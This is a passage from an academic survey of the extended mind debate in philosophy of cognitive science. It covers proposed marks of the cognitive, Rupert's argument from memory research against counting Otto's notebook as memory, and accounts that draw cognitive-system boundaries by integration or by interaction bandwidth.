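Aizawa (2010), in *This makes no sense in physical theory?*, answers that the strip gets longer when it warms up and the room does not, and that if Ross and Ladyman's rules of translation cannot express this, they should check the rules. He is surely right about the thermostat. An ordinary case from Adams and Maher also supports him: the board and pieces are constituents of a game of chess, while the pizza that the players eat only gives them the energy to play. But everyone can see where the metal strip ends, and the rules of chess determine what belongs to the game. We have no comparable way to determine what belongs to a calculation. The distinction therefore makes sense, but Hurley's complaint still stands, because we still do not know how to apply the distinction to the disputed cases.

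### Other marks of the cognitive

Rowlands (2009), in *Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive*, accepts the demand for a mark and argues that meeting it would dispose of the other objections as well. The defender could then show that outside processes have the mark, and nobody could accuse him of confusing causes with parts. Proper function and belonging to a subject, which he invoked against cognitive bloat, are two of the four conditions that he thinks make a process cognitive:

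1. It processes information, by manipulating and transforming structures that carry information.
2. Its proper function is to make information available that would otherwise not be, either to the person or to later stages of processing.
3. It does this by producing a representational state in the subject, with non-derived content.
4. It belongs to the subject of that state.

Rowlands claims only that these conditions are sufficient, and suspects they are not necessary. To avoid begging the question, he draws the first three from David Marr's theory of vision, in which everything happens inside the organism. The visual system turns the pattern of light on the retina into a sketch of edges and textures, then into one of larger regions, and so on. Each stage transforms a structure that carries information and makes new information available to the next. Rowlands then describes a Peruvian official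 who keeps records in knotted cords. The official ties the knots, forgets the details and later reads them back. Handling the knots transforms structures that carry information, its function is to make forgotten information available, and it ends in a perception and a belief with non-derived content.

Rowlands, like Adams and Aizawa, appeals to non-derived content but reaches a different conclusion. Rowlands requires the state that the process produces to have such content, and Otto's reading of his notebook would meet this condition.

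Looking through a telescope or using a calculator would meet it too. When someone looks through a telescope, everything that happens inside it satisfies the first three conditions, but Rowlands does not want to call those processes cognitive. Only the ownership condition excludes them, as it had to exclude the telephone directory. Rowlands admits that he can't yet fully explain ownership, but says that his opponents can't either. Ownership does not depend on location. If surgeons routed someone's gut through another person's body to pick up enzymes, the digestion would still belong to the person who ate the food and got the energy.

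This is a good argument against defining ownership by location, but Rowlands needs the notion of ownership more than Adams and Aizawa do. They can exclude the telescope without it, because the telescope's images lack non-derived content. Rowlands has no other way to separate the telescope from the knots, so the condition he leaves unexplained decides the disputed cases.

Adams and Maher try to say more about where non-derived content comes from. They begin with an idea from the philosopher John Haugeland. If we print "All frogs eat insects" and "Fido is a frog" on the backs of busy ants, the words will move around, but nothing interesting about frogs will result. If we get the same two sentences into someone's head, a new belief will probably appear, that Fido eats insects. In a mind, meanings influence what happens next. The same is true of a calculator, so Adams and Maher add that the system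 must care about getting things right. It must correct particular beliefs when they turn out false, revise its rules for forming beliefs when they work badly, and be ready to abandon its whole way of doing things, as Copernicus did when he gave up Ptolemy's astronomy.

Adams and Maher apply this to Otto. He goes to 11 East 53rd Street, finds no museum, makes a phone call and changes "East" to "West" in his notebook. He notices that what he writes while drunk misleads him, and tries to take more care. When a tremor makes his handwriting illegible, he gives up the notebook. They conclude that Otto and his notebook together take responsibility for what the notebook contains, which Nat and his cord could never do.

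One may object that Otto does all the correcting. Adams and Maher reply that Inga's memory of the address does not correct itself either, and we do not exclude it from her mind for that reason. This reply is reasonable, but it shows only that their condition describes whole systems. A hiker who pencils a missing footpath onto a printed map also finds an error, corrects it, and may throw the map away if it has too many errors. If the hiker and the map make up one thinking system, then so do most people and most of the records they keep up to date. If they don't, something other than self-criticism must explain why. As a mark of the cognitive, the condition would also leave out much of what psychologists study, because few animals and no infants seem ready to abandon their whole way of forming beliefs.

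### Doing without a mark

Facchin (2023), in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, argues that no one can supply a mark of the cognitive at present. Philosophers want one to decide which things think (plants and bacteria are among the disputed cases), which approaches to the mind are worth pursuing, and which disciplines belong to cognitive science. The everyday notion of cognition doesn't help, because people's intuitions differ. In one Swiss survey, 44 per cent of respondents thought robots were genuinely intelligent and 56 per cent did not.

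Facchin thinks science does no better, because its traditions imply incompatible marks. Some researchers hold that thinking is, in an important sense, independent of the environment, and others that it depends on the environment by its nature. Evidence can't easily decide between them, since they disagree about which findings concern cognition. Even a single tradition can produce conflicting marks. Among researchers who model living things as systems that act to confirm their own continued existence, some take cognition to cover all or nearly all life, and others restrict it to creatures capable of sophisticated reasoning about what would happen if things were different. Facchin allows that the traditions may one day merge, but anyone content to wait for that has little reason to look for a mark now.

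If he is right, Rowlands cannot use his conditions to show that the knots are part of a mental process, and Adams and Aizawa cannot use theirs to show that the notebook is not. They also lose some of the support they claim from scientific orthodoxy, since there is more than one orthodoxy.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Akagi (2018) notes in *Rethinking the Problem of Cognition* that they broadly agree on which topics belong to cognitive science, such as perception, memory and language. Fred Adams and Rebecca Garrison find it embarrassing that researchers cannot also say what cognition is. Allen (2017), in *On (not) defining cognition*, thinks this is no more embarrassing than biologists' failure to define life. Akagi would rather describe how expert judgements vary than correct them. Keijzer wants to give the field a clearer target and coins the word "cobolism" for the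 way a living system uses its structures, its processes and external events to keep its metabolism going. Because cobolism covers both bacteria and people, it would not tell us whether Otto's notebook holds a belief.

Adams and Aizawa have a serious reason for wanting a mark of the cognitive, since without one the dispute may be only about words. Clark and Chalmers say that the wider use of "cognitive" changes how scientists work. Adams and Aizawa answer that using "cognitive" to mean "avian" would also change how they work. But the people who disagree about Otto share a subject, because they all accept that Inga remembers the address and that someone working out 343 × 822 is thinking. They can ask which events belong to that calculation without settling whether bacteria think.

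A mark of the cognitive would answer this question only if every part of a cognitive process had to have it. Clark denies this, and Adams and Aizawa have not established it. If the mark applies only to whole processes, we could know exactly what makes calculating cognitive and still not know whether the written figures are part of it or an aid to it. The dispute needs a test for parts, so some philosophers look to experiments on how a part and a whole affect each other, a relation known as mutual manipulability, instead of relying on a mark.

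Clark and Chalmers need more than a test of what is part of a mental process when they say that Otto *believes* the museum is on 53rd Street just as Inga does. That claim puts his notebook entry in the same category as her memory. Whether the two belong in one category depends on how much they have in common, and psychologists can investigate that for memory without first defining cognition.

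## Whether a wider notion of memory loses explanatory power

Clark and Chalmers recommend using the word "belief" for things like Otto's notebook entry because the notion then becomes "deeper and more unified, and is more useful in explanation", and comes closer to naming a natural kind. By a natural kind they seem to mean an explanatory kind, so the recommendation depends on how the science turns out. Rupert (2013), in *Memory, Natural Kinds, and Cognitive Extension*, sets out the reasoning in steps and calls it the natural-kinds argument:

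1. If the most powerful known framework for explaining some range of things relies on certain kinds, we should at least tentatively accept that those kinds exist.
2. The most powerful known framework for explaining intelligent behaviour relies on kinds that have many instances outside the human organism.
3. So we should at least tentatively accept that human cognition is extended.

Rupert thinks some version of this argument is the most promising one for extension, because it relies on scientific results rather than intuitions about Otto. But he rejects step 2, for reasons that go back to *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, where he compared notebooks with what psychologists have found about memory. Memory is a fair test because Clark and Chalmers say the notebook plays the role of Otto's memory, and because most other mental abilities, including language, depend on remembering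 things. If Rupert is right, the natural-kinds argument fails, though minds might still extend for some other reason.

### Learning pairs in the head and on paper

In one type of experiment, people learn a list of married couples, such as John and Sally, until they can give the wife's name on hearing the husband's. The experimenters then say that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and read out the new pairs, in which John's wife is Mary. People learn the new pairs more slowly than they learned the old ones, and more slowly than they would learn a list of entirely new names. Psychologists call this negative transfer. The old link between John and Sally seems to interfere with learning the new one.

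Rupert asks what would happen if people wrote both lists down. They would put the old list aside and read their answers from the new one, so the old list would not interfere. There would be no learning curve either, because anyone who can take dictation and read their own handwriting would get every pair right at the first attempt. People do lose lists, but he sees no reason to expect them to lose lists at the rate they forget.

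Rupert's prediction about notebooks comes from common sense, since he cites no experiment on them, and a careless note-taker might do worse than he supposes. If she wrote both lists on one page and crossed nothing out, she might look up John and find Sally, which would be interference of a sort. But she could prevent this by crossing out entries, which she can't do with memories. Rupert relies on this contrast between people using their memories, who can't avoid interference and gradual learning, and people using paper, who can easily avoid both and would have trouble producing them.

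Otto's case involves this sort of material, because "the museum" and "53rd Street" are an arbitrary pair. If the museum moved, Inga might keep heading for the old address for a while, but Otto would only have to correct his notebook. The finding also extends beyond odd laboratory tasks. Rupert quotes the psychologist Gordon Bower, who says that closely related interference effects occur when people learn multiplication tables, sentences and stories.

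A defender of extension could say that interference is a fault, and that we need to separate the person from the notebook only when something goes wrong. Rupert replies with the generation effect, which helps memory. He describes a 1969 experiment by Samuel Bobrow and Bower, in which some people read sentences that linked pairs of words, such as "The cow chased the ball", while others made up their own. When later given "cow" and asked for its partner, those who had made up their own sentences did significantly better. More generally, people remember material better when they have worked on its meaning.

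People remember word pairs better when they make up the sentences linking them, but notebooks should not show this effect. Suppose an experimenter writes the pairs into people's notebooks, adding her own linking sentences for some people and the sentences they made up for others. If everyone may consult the notebook during the test, both groups should score about the same, because they only have to look up the answer. If people write the sentences in themselves, having made them up might help them find the right page in a cluttered notebook, but that advantage would disappear if they put all the pairs on a single page.

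### Keeping track of a conversation

Rupert's other example was a response to Mark Rowlands, who argued in 1999 that working memory, the memory people use while carrying out a task, is partly outside the head. People do complicated things quickly despite Miller's limit of about seven items in short-term memory, so Rowlands concluded that much of their working memory must be in external records.

Rupert replies that people manage long conversations without any external record. To answer a detailed criticism, someone has to remember what she said, what the other person objected to and how he put it. If she tried to keep track of this on paper, she would be writing and leafing through pages while he waited. The other person's latest remark can't serve as a record either, since it may be no more than "Oh, pshaw!"

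Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that people do this by holding a few cues in short-term memory, each of which gives quick access to a larger structure in long-term memory, such as a model of the discussion so far. The limit of seven applies to the cues, so a person can have far more than seven facts available. Rupert adds that chess grandmasters can play up to thirty games at once blindfolded.

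These examples show that Rowlands underestimated inner memory, but the word pairs are better evidence that notebooks belong to a different kind. Paper fails in conversation mainly because it is slow, and a faster device might not fail. Clark and Chalmers also reply to complaints about speed with the example of Lucy, who recalls things slowly but still believes them. But speed does not explain why a written list is free from negative transfer.

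### One test, two sets of curves

Rupert imagines giving a memory test to Otto, who writes word pairs in his notebook, and to Sarah, who memorises them. Suppose each has to learn twenty pairs. Sarah gets 6 right after one hearing and 11 after two, and she needs several more hearings to learn them all. Otto gets all 20 right after one hearing. These figures are invented, but Rupert's argument depends on learning curves with these shapes.

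Their results should differ in the following weeks too. John Anderson found that power functions fit much of the data on how people learn and forget. In a power function, the quantity changes as time raised to a fixed power. For Sarah, it might be

R = 0.8 × t⁻⁰·³,

where R is the proportion of pairs she still remembers and t is the number of days since she learned them. She would remember about 16 pairs after a day, 13 after two days, 9 after a week and 6 after a month. She loses pairs a few at a time, and more and more slowly.

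After a month, Otto still has all 20 pairs unless he has lost the notebook, in which case he has none. A large group of people like him would produce a smoother curve. If 1 per cent of the remaining notebooks were lost each day, the group would have 93 per cent of its pairs after a week, 74 per cent after a month and 3 per cent after a year, when people like Sarah would still remember about 14 per cent. The curves cross because the longer Sarah has remembered a pair, the less likely she is to forget it the next day, whereas a notebook that has lasted a year is as likely to be lost the next day as a new one.

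The argument requires only that the forgetting curve be gradual, since the written list gives the same score every day until it gives nothing. The curve may not be exactly a power function. If each person forgot at a constant rate, but some faster than others, the group average could look much like one.

The table shows what a psychologist could predict about each of them, and what she could predict if she knew only that both have some way of storing and retrieving information.

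| What the experimenter does | Sarah, from memory | Otto, from a written list | Prediction from "stores and retrieves information" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads out twenty pairs | Needs several hearings | Has them all after one | Each will be able to give some answers |
| Re-pairs the same names | Learns more slowly than with new names | Learns as fast as before, if he puts the old list away | None |
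| Has them make up linking sentences | Recalls more | Scores the same | None |
| Tests them after a month | Has lost many pairs, a few at a time | Has all of them or none | None |

### How wide the category should be

The last column illustrates a general problem. If psychologists define memory in enough detail to include interference, the generation effect and gradual forgetting, they can predict a great deal, but notebooks don't count as memory. A definition broad enough to include notebooks loses those predictions. Rupert presents this as a dilemma for the natural-kinds argument, which needs a kind that is both useful in science and common outside the organism.

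He calls the broad category generic memory. On one definition, a person remembers something if she has some sort of access to the information. He imagines a man who lives in a library and so remembers, in this sense, everything in its books. It is hard to find anything the man does that this fact explains. He can answer difficult questions, but so can most people, given time and a reason to look things up. To explain why he answers some questions faster than others, or misses some, we need to know whether he recalls the answer or has to find it in a book.

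This also counts against Clark and Chalmers's appeal to simplicity. An explanation of Otto's walk to the museum may well not need to mention that he reads a page. But that step explains why his results on the memory test differ from Sarah's, and *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* finds no equally powerful extended explanation that leaves it out.

Defenders of extension might point out that psychologists already use the word "memory" for different things. Remembering how to ride a bicycle, remembering a wedding and remembering that Paris is in France seem to depend on different systems. If memory can include all of these, perhaps it can include a notebook. Rupert answers that the inner systems have more in common with one another than any of them has with a notebook, and gives Anderson's power functions as an example. He also notes that psychologists who think memory is fragmented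 tend to give up the general category instead of widening it, citing Endel Tulving, who distinguished memory for events from memory for facts. Philosophers have similar doubts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on memory, it is unclear whether a single theory of remembering could apply to every type.

By 2013, Rupert was inclined to think that memory is not a natural kind. This complicates his 2004 position, which contrasted one explanatory kind, internal memory, with another, external aids. If inner memory is really several kinds, then the skin is not the only important boundary among ways of storing information. But this doesn't support counting the notebook as memory, because the notebook would have to belong to one of those kinds, and the evidence suggests that it belongs to none.

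To show that broad categories can be useful, Rupert proposes a way to recognise a good one. Scientists often begin with a simple model of one phenomenon and then adjust it to fit others, by adding a term or changing a number. Cases belong to one broad kind if such adjustments are enough to get from one to another, and to different kinds if scientists have to start again with a different model, however similar the cases seemed at first. He gives the example of two chemicals that feel as if they were at different temperatures only because they react differently with human skin. Physicists would not explain that difference with the theory that distinguishes warm water from cold.

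A term can be useful without naming a kind. People use "Bell Labs research" to refer to everything invented at Bell Labs, but nobody expects the inventions to work on a common principle. Rupert suspects that "memory" is a similarly convenient label. He reports that at a large international conference on memory in 2011, none of the hundreds of scientists, as far as he could tell, presented research on memory in general. He calls this anecdotal, and it is weak evidence because scientists usually specialise even when they study a real kind, just as few biologists would present a paper on life in general.

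### Parity, common sense and the man without a generation effect

Not all replies to Rupert defend the natural-kinds argument. Rowlands says that the parity principle was never a test of similarity and, like Sutton and Menary, he expects outside stores to differ from inner ones. These differences make it harder to believe that a memory and a notebook entry belong to one explanatory kind. Rowlands accepts that he then needs another reason to call the outside process cognitive, and he proposed his four conditions to supply it.

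Clark relies on a coarse, common-sense description of mental states and leaves cognitive science to fill in the details differently for Otto and Inga. Rupert reports that Clark also hopes for a science of the mind that uses several types of explanation, united because they all address what produces intelligent behaviour.

Common sense may not be on Clark's side, however. *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* points out that the sentence "Yesterday I saw my memory of last week's trip to the beach" sounds wrong. People don't ordinarily think that anyone can see a memory or a belief, but Otto can see his notebook entry. Clark can reply that common sense should be revised here, but then he needs a scientific reason for revising it, which brings us back to the experiments. Scientists' shared interest in intelligent behaviour is not such a reason, because it doesn't show that the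 behaviour has the same explanation in every case.

Rupert also argues against settling the matter with coarse descriptions. The short explanation of Otto's walk and the "Otto 2-step" are equally coarse, and both fit the walk. Rupert holds that when a more detailed model accounts for more of the behaviour, we should draw our conclusions about what exists from that model. The detailed models of memory distinguish recalling a pair from reading it.

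Wheeler challenges the demand for detail most strongly. He imagines a person who stores and retrieves information in the usual way, entirely inside her head, but whose memory does not show the generation effect. Psychologists would surely not conclude that she had no memory. So the generation effect is not essential to memory, and it seems unjustified to exclude notebooks for lacking it. He applies the same reasoning to other abilities. Someone immune to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of reds makes black more likely, can still make predictions.

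Rowlands had worried that this dispute would end in stalemate. Rupert assumes that mental states have finely specified roles, Wheeler assumes that they have coarse ones, and each can accuse the other of taking the conclusion for granted. Wheeler thinks his imaginary person breaks the deadlock, because psychologists would study her *as* someone with an unusual memory. He concludes that they must already be using a general notion of memory to organise their research.

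Rupert answers that a notion can organise research without naming a kind, as "Bell Labs research" might, and asks which property of ordinary people explains both their behaviour and that of Wheeler's person. A more direct answer is that she lacks only one effect. She presumably still learns gradually, mixes up John's wives and forgets more slowly over time. A psychologist could take the standard model of memory, set the benefit of making up sentences to zero and predict the rest of her results, so she passes Rupert's test for a broad kind. Otto's notebook has none of these features, and setting them all to zero would leave nothing of the model. We can agree that no single effect is essential to memory and still doubt that something with none of them is memory.

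### Symbols on paper

Wheeler (2015), in *A Tale of Two Dilemmas*, offers a different reply that does not depend on notebooks. It builds on his suggestion that a person's neural network and the symbols on the page in front of her can form a single physical symbol system.

He thinks this meets both sides of Rupert's dilemma. Psychologists who see the mind as a computer care about exactly how people combine symbols in logic or arithmetic, so some finely specified kinds have parts written on paper. The systems for logic, arithmetic and language are also alike in applying rules to structured symbols, so "physical symbol system" is a broad kind and not just a label.

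This is a more promising candidate than generic memory because it comes with a theory of how the parts work together. It would cover a person working out 343 × 822 on paper, but it leaves open whether Otto has a belief while his notebook is in his pocket. The category would also have to support predictions that hold whether people do sums on paper or mentally. Some probably would hold, since someone who has misunderstood the rule for carrying should make the same mistake either way. Others would fail, because carrying a figure in the head uses up attention that a written figure leaves free. How useful the category is depends on how many predictions hold and how many fail, which researchers could find out by comparing people's errors.

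### Whether a notebook does what memory does

Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, asks what memory is for instead of comparing details. He begins with Clark and Chalmers's four conditions, which suggest that memory is a container where people put beliefs, which stay unchanged until people take them out and accept them again. Research contradicts most of this picture. People remember many things they never believed, and what they retain depends more on how relevant it is to them and how deeply they thought about it than on whether they believed it. Memories change as the brain stores them and can change again with each recall. People also assess what comes to mind, using clues such as how detailed it is or how easily it came, and sometimes reject it. Much of what they know is inaccessible at any given moment, which is useful because recalling everything would overwhelm them.

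Ordinary human memory therefore meets only one of the four conditions, constant access. Michaelian tries weaker versions that both Otto and Inga would satisfy, but he thinks they still miss the most important point, that people construct their memories, whereas a notebook is for keeping exact copies. Remembering an event seems to use much the same brain network as imagining a future one, and some psychologists think remembering past events is useful mainly because it supplies material for imagining possible ones. Michaelian concludes that external memory is not memory, and says this is no more paradoxical than saying fool's gold is not gold. Loader (2013), in *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, similarly objects that Clark and Chalmers treat even Inga's memory as if it were a notebook. He suggests it might be better to think of remembering as a type of action.

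Michaelian admits that claims about what memory is for are somewhat speculative. Some remembering also has to be exact. Someone who has learned that 8 × 3 is 24 needs to recall that number, and Inga needs to recall the right street. A defender of extension could propose a narrower kind, the retention of plain facts, that includes both Inga's memory and Otto's notebook. But interference appears in experiments on word pairs, which test this kind of retention.

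Michaelian does not think his conclusion refutes the extended mind. He argues that if someone's brain contained a store that kept perfect copies, we would call it part of her mind, although it was not memory as we know it. By the parity principle, then, Otto's notebook may be part of his. This reply depends on the parity principle and on that judgement about the imagined brain. Anyone who makes it also gives up the claim under discussion, that a single notion covering Otto and Inga is more useful in explanation than two separate ones.

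### Categories for people and things together

A wider science of memory could have a separate category for systems made up of people and their records, so it does not have to put Otto's notebook and Inga's brain in one category. *Memory as a cognitive kind* (Pöyhönen 2015) compares three research programmes whose subject is called memory. Neuroscientists study processes inside the skull. Psychologists who study transactive memory take a pair of people as their unit, such as a husband and wife who prompt each other with details of a holiday until one of them recalls the name of the hotel. Merlin Donald studies records outside the body, from clay tablets to data banks, which he calls exograms, and how using them has changed the human mind.

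Pöyhönen draws on Richard Boyd's theory of kinds, on which a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism holds together. Members of a species, for example, resemble one another because they interbreed. If we know the mechanism, we can predict what will happen in new circumstances. We can predict how damage to the hippocampus will affect someone's ability to navigate if we know how the brain stores places. Similarly, knowing how couples prompt each other lets us predict when they will remember more together than they would apart. Pöyhönen thinks that all three categories support predictions of this type, and that science would gain nothing by reducing them to one.

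Pöyhönen acknowledges that his theory makes it easy for a category to count as a natural kind, and he wonders whether markets and storms would count too. He concludes that scientists can make reliable predictions with categories that are not natural kinds in any deep sense. So the success of research on couples shows that a category wider than the individual can be useful, but it doesn't settle whether one spouse's memory is literally part of the other's mind. It also doesn't support the claim that the wider notion is more unified. Pöyhönen puts Inga's memory in one category and Otto with his notebook in another.

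Mixed categories could still have laws. *Extended mind and artifactual autobiographical memory* proposes that people and objects can form new wholes, and that one important variable is how far someone depends on an object to remember a personal experience. A traveller who can describe a beach without her photographs depends on them less than one who recalls nothing until he sees them. Researchers could measure this dependence and test whether it predicts, for example, how a person's memories change when the photographs are lost or altered. They have already found that people remember a new file better after saving an old one, which is a regularity about a person and a store together.

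### What would justify a generic kind

Memory researchers have also recently considered widening their category to include imagination, and their debate shows what sort of evidence is relevant. According to *Interpreting Continuism as a Mechanistic Thesis*, De Brigard and Michaelian argue that memory and imagination belong to the same natural kind because the same cognitive system underlies both. Other researchers disagree, and the evidence is mixed. But both sides are arguing about whether the two share a mechanism, not just a description such as "storing and retrieving information". A defender of generic memory likewise needs either a mechanism or a quantity that varies among both inner and outer stores and predicts how people perform.

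A wider notion of memory might help explain how people choose where to look for information. Daniel Dennett has claimed that people's innate techniques for managing resources do not distinguish between inside and outside. Researchers could test this by asking people for facts they could either recall or look up in a notebook, varying how slow and how unreliable each store is, and recording which one they use. If speed and reliability predicted their choices, and knowing which store was in the head did not improve the prediction, the wider notion would help explain how people search, though not why they forget. Rupert replies to Dennett that inner and outer stores have measurably different effects, but those are effects on learning and recall. People might still use a single rule to choose between stores.

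Another candidate comes from Anderson's work on forgetting. He argued that human memory keeps an item accessible to the extent that the person is likely to need it, as estimated from how often and how recently she has used it. Some outside stores behave similarly. If a woman always puts documents back on top of the pile on her desk, those she used this morning will be quick to find and those she used last year will be near the bottom. Researchers could time her searches, fit a curve relating search time to last use, and see whether a model of human recall could produce the same curve with a few numbers adjusted. If so, her pile would pass Rupert's test for a broad kind.

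Otto's notebook might not pass. If he writes entries in the order he learns them and never rearranges them, using the museum's address makes it no quicker to find the next day, unless wear makes the notebook fall open at that page. The telephone directory would also fail, which defenders of extension would welcome. But a cutlery drawer might pass, if the spoons people use most end up on top, and nobody thinks spoons are memories. So even a precise regularity that holds both inside and outside the head would not be enough. It would also have to predict something about what people learn, recall or get wrong, because psychologists wanted a category of memory to make such predictions.

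## Boundaries set by lasting or tight connection

On the complementarity view, Otto's notebook could be quite unlike a memory and still belong to the same system as his brain. To find out whether it does, some philosophers ask which things keep working together over months and years, and others ask which things affect one another most strongly at the time. The answers can differ. Someone may carry a phone for years but interact little with it on most days, whereas someone who hires a car for a weekend interacts with it constantly while driving.

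### What stays from task to task

Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, notes that psychologists test people with many kinds of materials and find stable patterns, for example in how children come to understand that other people can have false beliefs. Rupert infers that each person contains at least one lasting, integrated system, because otherwise this success would be a mystery. The inference doesn't rule out other systems, but the inner one can also explain the cases that defenders of extended cognition cite, such as shuffling Scrabble tiles. An extended model has to include the inner system, the tiles and the interactions between them, and then adds the claim that the whole is a further cognitive system. Rupert thinks this claim explains nothing.

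He admits a catch. Whatever integrates the inner system might also integrate a system with outside parts, and then we would have to accept that one too. So he needs an account of integration that does not mention the skin. He thinks the heart of intelligence is flexibility, which people achieve by having many mechanisms ready to work together in different combinations. His definition applies to one person at one time:

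1. Take the mechanisms that have made a distinctive contribution to any of the person's intelligent behaviour, and form every set of two or more.
2. For each set and each form of behaviour, split the set in two in every possible way, and find the probability that one part contributes given that the other does.
3. Rank all these probabilities.
4. Find the gap between the high ones and the low ones.
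5. Count how often each mechanism appears above that gap, and rank the mechanisms by this count.
6. Find the gap in the second ranking.
7. The cognitive system consists of all and only the mechanisms above it.

The list of probabilities grows quickly as mechanisms are added. Rupert considers only how three visual mechanisms and one that controls movement help someone avoid obstacles, and in the corrected version of his paper he counts fifty probabilities (the journal printed a miscalculation). The probability that one mechanism contributes given that another does can differ from the reverse. If the visual mechanisms are guiding someone round the furniture, the movement mechanism is almost certainly at work, but it can also work without them, as when people cross familiar rooms in the dark.

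In a smaller, invented case, a woman has a phone and three bodily mechanisms, one for recognising what she sees, one for recalling facts and one for keeping her attention on a task. She does ten kinds of task, and all three bodily mechanisms contribute every time. If we count only pairs, to keep the numbers small, the bodily mechanisms form three. Each pair gives two probabilities of 1, such as the probability that recalling contributes given that recognising does, and the reverse. Each bodily mechanism therefore appears in four probabilities for each kind of task. If she always uses the phone for some kind of task, it forms three more pairs, and the phone and each bodily mechanism then appear in six probabilities each for that kind of task.

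| How she uses the phone | Appearances of each bodily mechanism | Appearances of the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Always, for two kinds of task | 44 | 12 |
| Always, for five kinds | 50 | 30 |
| Always, for nine kinds | 58 | 54 |
| One time in fifty, for all ten kinds | 50 | 30 |

In the top row, the phone is a special-purpose tool and falls outside her cognitive system. With nine kinds of task, it probably falls inside. Rupert accepts this, since he mentions an iPhone as a possible member. With five, the answer depends on whether there is a clear gap. Rupert expects one if integrated systems are a natural kind, but he allows that there could be several, and so perhaps nested systems.

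The bottom row gives an odd result, because a tool she hardly touches scores as well as one she depends on for half of what she does. She rarely uses the phone when she recognises something, so that probability is 0.02 and falls below the gap. But whenever she does use the phone she is recognising something, so the reverse probability is 1, and half the phone's appearances still count. Rupert is aware that his measure ignores how often things happen. He has seen the band Yes twice, both times with the singer Jon Anderson, so for him the probability of seeing Anderson at a Yes concert is 1. He suggests discounting small samples, but one time in fifty over several years is not a small sample. A better repair would be to credit a mechanism only when it is the one that the others make likely. The phone in the bottom row would then score nothing. The mechanisms of self-control, which Rupert wants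 to include because they are usually at work whenever anything else is, would still be included.

The result also depends on how we count mechanisms. If the phone is one mechanism, it can qualify by serving nine kinds of task. But if we count its map, calculator and calendar separately, as Rupert does with edge detection and distance perception, each serves only one or two kinds of task and none qualifies, though the screen might.

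Oxygen contributes to everything a person does, so it would score very highly. Rupert excludes it because it does nothing distinctive for thinking that it does not also do for digestion. Light is harder to exclude, because vision uses it in a way that digestion does not. He answers that light is a quantity, not a mechanism, and that each photon contributes once and is gone, whereas a cognitive system consists of particular things that contribute repeatedly. This reasoning also excludes the paper on which someone works out 343 × 822, if she takes a fresh sheet for every sum. But if she wears the same glasses every day, they contribute to almost everything she does by sight, just as the lenses in her eyes do, and it is hard to see how the rule could include the lenses and exclude the glasses.

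### Ageing brains and passing assemblies

In *Dynamic Cognitive Systems*, Felipe De Brigard objects that Rupert's account cannot accommodate brains that change while abilities stay the same. As people age, they do some tasks with areas nearer the front of the brain instead of areas nearer the back. Rupert replies that he is defining a person's whole system at a given time, not a fixed network for each task, so one mechanism can replace another. Disuse also reduces the number of high probabilities that involve a mechanism. If a mechanism has high probabilities in both directions with each of twelve others, it appears in 24 high probabilities. Once the others carry on without it, the probability that it contributes given that they do falls towards zero, and it appears in only 12.

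That still leaves it with half its score, for the same reason as the seldom-used phone. Rupert therefore amends the definition to ask what each mechanism *would* contribute if the person faced various tasks in realistic situations. The score of a mechanism that no longer works then drops to zero. The amendment also helps a phone bought this morning, which has no history but would contribute to many tasks this week. But realistic situations include many in which the phone is flat or at home, and very few in which its owner has lost the use of her visual cortex. How much a tool counts therefore depends on which situations we call realistic, and Rupert only sketches how to choose them.

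De Brigard also doubts that we can sort behaviour into kinds by working up from mechanisms. Remembering the museum's address might be a task of its own or one instance of retrieving facts, and the probabilities would depend on which we choose. In response, Rupert would begin with everyday categories, such as language, mathematics, vision and memory, and let research revise them. Sciences usually proceed this way, but until then, people who prefer different categories can get different boundaries.

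Clark does not think the parts of a cognitive system need to last. According to his principle of ecological assembly, which Rupert quotes, a clever thinker combines, as needed, whatever resources solve the problem well enough with the least effort. On his view, the cognitive system is centred on the organism but grows and shrinks with the task. It includes the page while someone is multiplying on paper, but not after she stops.

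Rupert objected in 2004 that extended systems would mostly last only moments, which makes it hard to study how they change. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a girl's arithmetic improved between March and June. The girl used a calculator in March and paper in June. If the calculator was part of the system in March and the paper was part of it in June, no single system improved, and the psychologist has to go back to studying the girl. Clark's view allows this because it keeps the organism as a lasting core. Short-lived systems can also be real, just as a jury that sits for only a week can reach a verdict that no juror could reach alone.

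But something has to recruit the parts, and before the larger system exists, only the organism can do that. A defender of the embedded hypothesis will say that the organism was the thinker all along. The reply is that the organism can assemble the larger system and then be one part of it, as someone can found a company and then be one part of it. Rupert keeps asking what we gain by positing the larger system rather than just an organism using tools, and ecological assembly alone does not answer that question.

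In *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind*, a review of Rupert's 2009 book of that name, Sneddon objects that Rupert's principle comes from research that already treats the individual as the unit. If some explanations that include outside things turned out to be very good, they might teach us something new about what cognition is, and the principle may leave no room for that. The 2019 paper partly answers this objection, since it lets an outside thing qualify, but only if its contribution resembles those of the inner system's parts.

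### Cutting where interaction is thin

The philosopher John Haugeland looked at how much passes between things. According to Adams and Maher, he drew on Herbert Simon's systems analysis. Simon noticed that many complex things are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. His example was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions inside them. Heat evens out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms, so for short periods we can treat each room on its own.

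Distance is a poor guide to such divisions. A philosophy department may have offices all over a campus, yet its members argue together about whom to hire and then send the dean a short report. Their discussion is a high-bandwidth interaction within one part of the university, while the report is a low-bandwidth interaction between parts. Haugeland proposes putting the boundary where interaction is low-bandwidth.

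Haugeland applied the idea of close connection to his drive from Berkeley to San Jose. He took Interstate 880 south, stayed on it and got off at the end. If he had memorised a map, it would have been part of the intelligent system that found the way. He thought the road did the same job and was just as closely connected with him. Adams and Maher contrast this with an imaginary Haugeland who has memorised the number of steps and turns. This Haugeland moves along the same road, but the road plays no part in working out where to go.

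Edwin Hutchins applied a similar test to naval crews. In a remark that Rupert quotes, he puts the boundary of a cognitive system at a "steep gradient" in how densely things interact. Interacting here means transforming representations, such as turning a bearing into a line on a chart. He concluded that a crew and its instruments sometimes form one cognitive system.

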